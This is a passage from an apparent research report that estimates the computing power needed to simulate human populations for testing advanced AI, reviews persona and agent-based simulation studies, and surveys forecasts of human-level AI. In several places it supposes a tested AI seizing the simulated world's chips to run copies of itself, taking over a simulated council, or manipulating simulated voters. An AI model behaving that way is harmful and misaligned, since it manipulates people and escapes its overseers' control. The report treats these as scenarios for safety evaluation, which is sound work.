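8 × 10^9 × 10^15 × 1 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s

before the developer adds anything for the surroundings.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold chips with the combined computing power of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 has a specification of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but fairly imprecise. On paper, all these chips together could therefore perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and the simulated world would need 200 times as much.

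Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* puts average growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. If growth has continued at that rate, the stock had reached about 10^23 FLOP/s by the start of October 2026, and the simulated world would need about 80 times as much.

No developer could use all of those chips. The largest single data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, or 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per person, it could simulate 2.9 million people, so simulating the whole world's population would take about 2,700 such data centres. The computing capacity of the largest single site has grown by about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, though Epoch AI expects nothing meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half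 of 2027.

A developer can spread the work over several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That would have been enough to simulate 3.4 million people, roughly the population of Uruguay, if OpenAI had used none of it for research or customers.

The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 people, a nation of 320 million and the world. Figures are in FLOP/s, for people simulated at normal speed, without their surroundings. The per-person figure for functional equivalents is Carlsmith's; the others depend on the assumptions above.

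| Simulated people | One person | 10,000 people | 320 million people | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following agents | 10^2 | 10^6 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Language-model personas | 10^11 | 10^15 | 3.2 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Functional equivalents | 10^15 | 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Brain emulations (spike level) | 10^18 | 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 |

Ten thousand functional equivalents would need about 5,000 H100s, a third of one percent of Colossus 2. The developer simulating the town of 20,000 would need twice that, which is well within the means of a large AI company. A nation of functional equivalents would need eight times the world's stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Ten thousand spike-level emulations would need more than three data centres the size of Colossus 2.

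By this estimate, running a persona for every person on Earth at normal speed would take less than a third of Colossus 2. To simulate ten years of their lives in a month, the developer would need 120 times as much computing power, or about 10^23 FLOP/s, which is roughly the whole world's stock in October 2026. Running a simulation more slowly reduces the computing power it needs but lengthens the wait for results. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could run eight billion functional equivalents at one two-hundredth of normal speed, but the first simulated year would take 200 years to complete.

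The uncertainty about how much computing a single brain needs matters as much as any of these choices. Carlsmith's plausible range includes both 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s per person. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, could run 290 million functional equivalents at the lower figure, most of the population of the United States, but only 29,000 at the higher one, about the population of a small town.

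When the simulated people need little computing, their surroundings can easily need more than they do. Suppose the simulated world has as many AI chips as the real one had at the end of 2025, and the AI under test takes control of them. It might use them to run copies of itself, and the developer would have to run those copies for real to find out what they do. E could then reach 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This would add only half a percent to the computing needed for eight billion functional equivalents, but it is 50 times the computing needed for eight billion personas. Simulating each chip down to its logic elements would take far more computing than running the AI's programs directly on a real chip. The developer could give the simulated world fewer chips, but then the test would not show what the AI does when it has plenty of them.

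### Memory, messages and data

The figures for installed computing power are likely to overstate how much is usable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, that real performance can differ, and that some delivered chips are not yet running. The sales estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If chips reached only a third of their specified performance in a simulation, every estimate of the population that Colossus 2 could simulate would fall by two thirds.

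Memory may be a tighter limit than FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strength of every synapse. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved memory but required more computation. At 10,000 terabytes per brain, storing separate brains for 10,000 people would take 100 million terabytes.

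Personas largely avoid this problem, because one copy of a model can play thousands of people. Each persona needs separate storage only for its own history. At one megabyte of text per person, the histories of everyone on Earth would take up 8,000 terabytes, less than Izhikevich needed for one brain. Functional equivalents could need any amount of storage per person between these two extremes, depending on how much of their minds two people can share without becoming the same person.

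The chips also need enough memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which they move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI notes that bandwidth is especially important when an AI works with long texts. To speak as a persona with a long history, the AI has to read a long text each time. If the developer shortens that history to save time, a simulated shopkeeper may forget that she ever had a competitor.

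Simulated people also have to exchange messages, often between machines. This is manageable for personas. At about 20 bits per token, 50,000 tokens a day come to roughly 12 bits a second for each person, or about 10^11 bits a second for the world. People who see and hear need much more. Bostrom estimates that human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits a second, so if all of it travelled between machines, eight billion people would need 8 × 10^17 bits a second. A developer can reduce the traffic by putting neighbours on the same machine, though this helps less with people who spend much of their time talking online to people in other countries.

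Conversation also limits how far extra chips can speed up a simulation. A councillor has to hear a speech before replying to it, so a debate of 500 speeches takes at least 500 steps, one after another. With 120 times as many chips, the developer could simulate 120 towns at once, but might not finish one debate 120 times faster.

This computing power is useless without software for the minds, and Carlsmith repeatedly warns that the right software may be very hard to create. As an example of how much computation training can take, he cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as many operations to train as it uses to classify one picture. If the developer can train one general mind and adapt it to each citizen, that training run serves the whole population. But if every citizen needs a separate training run, simulating a nation would take far more computation than the table shows.

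An emulation also needs a scan of a person's brain. When researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the computer's errors. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, though AI is quickly taking over this kind of correction. Personas and functional equivalents don't need scans, but they need some description of who each person is, what they want and whom they know. A developer can invent those details from census statistics if the test only requires a plausible nation, but would need much of this information about real residents to predict what an AI would do to a particular nation.

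## How well can human populations be simulated today?

Researchers have simulated more than six billion people at once, and they have built personas of individual Americans from two hours of conversation with each. Nobody has yet done both in the same simulation. So far, simulations of larger populations have represented each person in less detail.

### Six bytes per person

Parker and Epstein ran their global epidemic model with 6.57 billion rule-following agents, distributed geographically like the real population. Influenza infected 2.4 billion of them before herd immunity ended the epidemic. The run took just under eight hours on four servers. A 300-million-agent version covering only the United States took about twenty minutes.

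Parker and Epstein's model is fast because it processes only agents who are contagious or have symptoms, and most agents are neither most of the time. It gives each agent it processes a timetable of contacts with family, with colleagues or classmates, and with strangers. For everyone else, it stores little more than an age, a state of health and a place in a family. This basic record takes up less than six bytes.

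An AI under test could make this shortcut useless. An epidemic starts with a few people, but an AI that sets prices or chooses what everyone reads affects the whole population from the first day, so the program would have to simulate everybody.

Parker and Epstein used plausible assumptions about swine flu to show what their platform could do, and they expressly declined to call the disease model validated. Governments and health organisations have used agent-based models to plan for smallpox, bird flu and other diseases, so people making real decisions have found the approach useful. But simulating a large number of agents is not evidence that those agents behave like people.

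### From 25 villagers to a million users

Early populations of language-model personas were much smaller. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 personas living in a virtual town called Smallville for two simulated days. During that time, the share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. This was measured by interviewing the personas about one another, and only 1.3% of the 453 answers were made up. The researchers were interested in whether the town was believable, and they had no real town to compare it with.

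Later systems grew quickly. *GenSim* (2024) presents a platform for more than 100,000 agents. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues simulated the lives of more than 10,000 agents in a city, with five million interactions, to study political polarisation, inflammatory messages, universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. They report that the outcomes align with real-world results. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to test an AI's effects on a society, though the comparison was only possible because the real results already existed. AgentSociety is much larger than Smallville but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, controls its agents' behaviour more strictly.

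*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a million users on a version of the social network X. A few well-followed users posted four true news stories and four false ones, and the false stories led to more posts. The run covered three simulated hours, in 60 steps of three minutes each. An ordinary user had a 1% chance of becoming active in each step, so the average user was active 0.6 times and about 55% were never active. Even so, the experiment occupied 24 high-end chips for up to a week.

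In OASIS's simulation of a million social network users, at most about 450,000 can have called a language model, and most of those did so only once or twice. This could be realistic, because many real users do nothing on a social network for three hours. But real users would also be working, cooking, and talking to people in the same room during that time, and OASIS simulates none of that.

Yang and colleagues used smaller runs to recreate 198 real cases of a post spreading among 100 to 700 users. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30%, and the simulated chains of reposts were too short. In another experiment, the agents saw comments that had already received one dislike. Human users tend to correct an unfair dislike, but the agents were more likely to add their own. An AI under test could therefore probably turn such a population against somebody more easily than it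 could turn real people against them.

### A billion agents without a live language model

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* makes the largest claim. It describes a system called Light Society, whose biggest experiment simulates how opinions on statements such as "The Earth is flat" or "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment" spread among a billion agents. No agent calls a language model during the experiment, because the researchers consider that infeasible at this scale. Instead, they prepare a substitute in advance.

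First, they take a pair of people described in a real survey, the World Values Survey, and give each an opinion: agree, disagree or neutral. They ask a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, what the second person would think after hearing from the first. They do this about 400,000 times for each statement. Then they train a small neural network to imitate the answers. Finally, they run the small network on every possible combination of speaker, listener and opinions, and store the results in a table with

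10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million entries

During the simulation, the program looks up the result in this table whenever one agent influences another. A billion agents share the 10,000 profiles, so about 100,000 agents have the same one. A fifth of the agents influence others, and the rest only listen.

These agents are at the rule-following level of the four levels of fidelity, although a language model supplied their rules. An AI placed among them could therefore not hold a conversation with any of them. The researchers have also run Light Society with live language models, using smaller populations. An intermediate method is to ask a language model about types of people instead of individuals. Yang and colleagues list a system, AgentTorch, that covers 8.4 million agents this way, with one set of answers for everyone in a group, such as an age group.

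The substitute adds a second source of error, because the small network may be wrong about Gemini, which may itself be wrong about people. The researchers measured this second error and found that versions of the network that were about equally good at predicting single answers could differ several-fold in how far they misjudged the share of listeners who change their minds. They chose a version that did well on both. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions followed similar paths whether the program used Gemini, the substitute, or a mixture of the two.

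They have much less evidence on the first error. In a bargaining game where one agent proposes how to split 100 units of money, agents offered 41 on average, and human players usually offer between 40 and 50. But for the spread of opinions, they don't compare the agents with real people who heard the same arguments. The language of the conversation also affects the results. In conversations about short videos and attention spans, agents changed their minds 30% of the time in Chinese and 25% in French.

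The results of five runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01%, as expected when averaging over so many agents. This shows that chance had little effect on the results, but if the table is wrong about people, every run will be wrong in the same way. The researchers say that the results are hypotheses to check and are not evidence about real societies on their own.

### How closely a persona matches its original

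To test whether personas resemble people, researchers can build personas of real individuals and ask the personas and the individuals the same questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice.

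To create a persona, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to imitate that person. The first version of the study became known for the figure of 85%, which is a ratio:

relative accuracy = persona's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the following results for the General Social Survey. The last column is the ratio.

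| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Persona with demographic details only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Persona with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Persona with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, with interview and surveys | 75.2% | 95% |
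| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answers already scores a relative accuracy of 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The interview is still clearly useful, because it closes half the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers. The interview and surveys together close two thirds of the gap. Demographic details such as age and politics, which many simulations rely on, close almost none of it.

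The interviews did not help predict choices in the economic games, where players decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might cheat. None of the personas predicted a person's choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. They tended to act too much like the earnings-maximising people in economics textbooks, and better information about the individuals did not correct this.

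Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used personas built from people's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the personas' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from sharing misinformation to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. Much of the material was new, so the language model was less likely to have seen the results during training. The personas were no more accurate than ones with only demographic details. The correlation between a persona's answers and the real person's averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Peng and colleagues note that this is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

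The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported much higher correlations, partly because it calculated them differently. If people rate how much they like holidays and parking fines, a persona built without any information about a particular person will still rate holidays higher, so its answers across the two questions will correlate well with that person's. Peng and colleagues instead calculated correlations across people, one question at a time. In this example, that means checking whether the people who like holidays more than others have personas that do too. This is harder to get right, and it is the relevant measure for an AI test in which it matters who gives way.

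The personas in Peng and colleagues' studies also missed the averages, typically by about a third of a standard deviation. This is a problem even for a developer who needs only accurate totals, not predictions of who gives way. Asking ten real people would estimate the average about as well. The personas' answers also varied less than people's did. Park and colleagues found the same problem, although the interviews and surveys reduced it by more than half. Too little variety can matter a great deal in a simulated society, because riots and new political parties often start with people whose views are far from the average.

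Simulations are better at predicting which of several treatments will have more effect on a group. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, then a leading language model, to predict the outcomes of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the largest test of such simulations at the time, and reports that the predictions captured 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after adjusting for measurement error.

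A model can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, personas based on interviews and surveys got the ranking nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects. But the simulated effects were typically almost five times as large as the real ones. Five experiments are too few to generalise from, but if the pattern holds, a developer could use personas to learn which of two AIs would mislead more voters, though not whether either would mislead enough to change an election.

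### People who have never met such an AI

Even perfect survey predictions would not show how people would respond to an AI more capable than any they have dealt with. Surveys mostly ask people about opinions they already have or situations they know. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and contained clues to the answer for another four in ten. For example, a participant who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. No interview can contain similar clues about how she would react to an AI that knows her better than her friends do, because she has never met one and doesn't know the answer herself.

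The most accurate model in the table has the same difficulty. It learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, and there are no such answers about an AI nobody has used yet. Studying how people respond to existing AIs helps only partly, as with the surrogates in Hibbard's test, because the developer wants to know about the next AI.

People also might not do what they say they would. A survey can ask whether someone would hand over control of their savings to an AI, but the developer needs to know whether they would do it after six months of good advice from that AI. The economic games are closer to real behavior than the surveys are, because players make choices with money at stake, and the interviews gave no advantage in those games.

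Language models also tend to be agreeable. Companies train them to be helpful to users, and Anthis and colleagues warn that this can make simulated people too compliant. They cite research in which GPT-4 was more trusting than human players of a trust game, and trusted the other player more when told "you need to trust the other player". People did not respond to this instruction in the same way. Compliant simulated people are easy to manipulate, so if an AI being tested takes over a simulated council by telling the councillors to trust it, the developer learns little about whether it could take over a real one.

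A clever AI might also learn to exploit how similar the personas are. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose a number from 11 to 20. Each receives that many points, plus 20 more if their number is exactly one lower than their opponent's. Language models almost always choose 19 or 20, while people's choices vary widely, with a median of 17. An AI that meets only personas could do well by choosing 18 or 19, and the developer would overestimate how easily it could outwit people.

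A simulated society also runs for much longer than a survey, which gives each persona more chances to diverge from the person it simulates. If a persona has a 90% chance of making the same choice as that person at each step, the chance that it matches 20 choices in a row is only about 12%. A larger population does not average these errors out, because personas that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes. Independent errors would matter less, since one persona's overspending could offset another's underspending.

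Some researchers doubt that these problems are permanent. Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false ones. A developer could use personas in the same way. An AI manipulating simulated voters would be a good reason to investigate further, even if real voters would have resisted. It would be much riskier to conclude that the AI is harmless because no problems appeared in the simulation.

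### A company's plan to simulate eight billion people

The startup Simile hopes to sell simulations of human behaviour to companies and other organisations. According to Peng and colleagues, it grew out of the interview study and has raised $100 million. Percy Liang asks in *Simulation*, a post on Simile's website, "How do we simulate eight billion people over a year?" He presents this as a research challenge for the company and gives no date for meeting it.

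Liang lists two other challenges. Simile needs faithful models of people and their surroundings, and he says current language models do not capture the nuances of human behaviour. He wants to collect new kinds of data and train models that can extrapolate to new situations. Peng and colleagues' new studies exposed the same weakness, so the company and its critics seem to agree on what current models lack.

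He approaches the problem of scale by building models that work at several levels of detail. Such a model might simulate a few thousand shoppers individually and treat the rest of the country as statistics. Simile could therefore model eight billion people without simulating each one as a persona. That may be enough for a company that wants to know whether remote work would hurt productivity, which is one of Liang's examples. It is less suitable for testing an AI that can choose whom to talk to, because the AI might pick someone who exists only as part of a statistic.

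The remaining challenge is knowing whether to trust the simulations' predictions. Liang wants them to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Simile can check this for ordinary business decisions by making many predictions and comparing them with what happens. For the release of the first superhuman AI, there would be no earlier cases to check against.

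### Minds and brains

In the closest attempts to build a functional equivalent of a human mind, researchers train language models on human behaviour. Anthis and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which Binz and colleagues trained a model on data from 160 psychological experiments and found that it predicted people's choices better than existing theories of cognition did. But laboratory choices are only a small part of what a model would have to predict to simulate a shopkeeper over a winter.

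Anthis and colleagues also warn that language models can behave like people while working quite differently inside. In personality tests, for example, a model may reproduce the broad pattern of human answers but not the answers to individual questions. The different inner workings would not matter if the model always behaved as people do, but researchers can only compare the two in a limited number of situations, and a model that works differently is more likely to behave differently in the situations they did not test.

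Brain emulation avoids this problem by copying the brain's workings, but it is much further from simulating a human. As of 2025, the largest brain researchers had mapped completely was the fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of the whole brain.

Simulated networks are already much larger than the brain maps. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a network of up to 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, running on 14,012 chips. They based its structure on brain scans of a living person. Such scans show roughly which regions are connected, but not how individual neurons are connected, so the network lacks the detailed wiring that makes one person different from another.

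Even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a human brain. It shows which neurons connect, but does not fully determine how strong the connections are, how they change as the person learns, or how the brain's chemistry affects them. Researchers would also need recordings from living brains to check an emulation against, and they can currently record only a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons at once. The fly models passed tests of this kind for feeding and grooming. A human emulation would need to pass similar tests for abilities such as speech and memory before anyone could rely on it to stand in for a person.

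The first successful human emulation would also provide only one person. To fill a town of 20,000, a developer would have to scan thousands of different people or make copies of the same one. The copies would diverge as they lived separate lives, but they would all start with the same memories, profession and weaknesses, so an AI that learned how to persuade one of them would probably know how to persuade the others.

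## When might AI reach human level?

Forecasts from 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the 2050s. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and many are also predicting different milestones. An AI that can replace a company's programmers might arrive long before one that can also replace its lawyers, accountants and sales staff.

### Replacing the programmers, then everyone else

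The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at almost all mental work. An automated coder might be very bad at running a shop, so it need not be human-level AI, but TED-AI certainly would be.

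In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two median dates for the automated coder: mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. A forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the median date as after it. Both forecasts relied heavily on the length of the programming tasks AI could complete. But nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before a company can do without its programmers, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to start from uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies.

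Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The wait for an automated coder is then

wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and D is the time that uplift minus one takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. That gives a wait of about 21 months from August 2026, which ends in May 2028.

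The answer depends heavily on u, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, at which the wait more than doubles and ends in spring 2030. The AI Futures Project also has a fuller model, in which AI speeds up its own development. Using that model, Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for whatever the model leaves out.

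### Two years of progress in one

These forecasts moved sharply in November 2026 because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

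METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI itself, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. That assumption could prove wrong, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown and several rival companies have supported him, but the US president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

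Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind this update. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Critics have also questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

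Anthropic employees using its best internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the company is progressing only about twice as fast, either they overestimate the help they get or their own output isn't the main limit on progress. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

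Other companies give dates only slightly later. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That target covers only one occupation, so OpenAI could meet it before anyone has human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, makes a broader forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Ten months earlier he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

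Hassabis's definition is close to this report's definition of human-level AI, but the test he proposes for it is much harder, and nearly every capable person would fail it. Developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

### Better than nine professionals in ten

The latest prominent date comes from a panel of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful desk tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, so an AI that charges $300 an hour for the work of a $50-an-hour accountant would not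 qualify.

The panel's median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, gave 2047. These dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is only approximate. The institute also counts AGI as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has, which could take a while.

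Coding is well suited to AI because a program can often check whether code works. A negotiator may not know for years whether a deal was good, so an AI has fewer clear results to learn from. One occupation that is hard to automate for this reason is enough to delay AGI under the institute's definition, but it would not delay an automated coder.

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can move a forecast by decades. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but they gave the same chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. The gap probably has more to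 do with how people respond to the word "occupation" than with AI.

As of 26 July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on school-level maths and learn an old Atari game, among other things. The second requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, answer difficult exam questions, write programs, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The robot task makes the second standard harder to meet than human-level AI, which covers only mental work, but its written tests cover much less than a whole working life.

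| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Unclear whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
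| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Predates METR's November report |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Includes a robotics task; predates METR's November report |
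| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines better at every task | 50% by 2047 | Three years old |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Three years old |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation | Median of 2050 | Arrives before 2100; predates METR's November report |

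Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Progress that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

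But a forecaster can be right about benchmarks without learning much about human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes how much benchmarks reveal about AGI as a crucial disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil could expect the same test scores as Lifland and still give a much later date, because he thinks those scores are weaker evidence that AI is close to doing everything people do.

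### What current systems can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of three hours and six minutes at 80% success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and most of that rise had happened before the survey closed.

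METR could say only that the preview's time horizon at 50% success was at least 16 hours, because its tasks do not give reliable measurements beyond that. Sixteen hours is about two working days, while many jobs involve projects that take months.

Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are easy to check. At 90% success, the predicted horizon was only hours or days. An AI rewriting a large program can run tests after every change and correct its mistakes, but a shopkeeper opening a second shop can't test the expansion repeatedly beforehand.

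In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks METR's horizons and the forecasts that rely on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than a benchmark and success is harder to define. From June to October, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that simply extends the benchmark trend. But it doesn't directly contradict METR's report on Anthropic, because Naam had little data from that company.

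Other tests measure how well an AI copes with something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

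The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and helps it keep track of what it has seen. The foundation obtained 62.7% with its standard harness, which it uses for every company's model, so this score is the fair one for comparing models. It obtained 99.9% with a harness that included memory-management features OpenAI had designed. The higher score is still relevant to what AI can do at work, since an employer would let an AI use good tools.

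OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported in September. A perfect score on short puzzles is weak evidence that an AI could take over a bookkeeper's job for a year. Hassabis said in an April interview, described by Tom's Guide, that AI still lacked continuous learning and reliable memory, both of which a bookkeeper needs. Astra came out after that interview, and its harness may help with memory, but neither ARC-AGI-3 score measures whether it can learn a job over months.

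### An early, a middle and a late date

The early date for comparing these forecasts with progress in simulating populations is the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that TED-AI will arrive by then if nobody slows development. TED-AI has to match the best experts, so human-level AI would arrive no later. The forecast depends heavily on METR's report, and one company's redacted data may not represent the rest of the industry.

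The middle date is October 2032, Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system. It combines the predictions of about 1,900 forecasters, most of whom presumably aren't promoting an AI company. Many of them may have moved their predictions earlier since July. The system must also be able to assemble a model car, so an AI that only has to do mental work could arrive sooner.

The late date is 2050, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts for when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation, assuming it does so before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 60% chance that AI will not meet this standard by 2050. AI that only matched a capable person would come earlier, perhaps by several years.

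## How long could the gap between the two be?

When human-level AI arrives, its developer may have too little computing power to simulate the population a test requires. The wait until there is enough, in years, is

gap = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor is the number by which the developer's computing power multiplies each year. If the developer already has enough, the gap in computing is zero.

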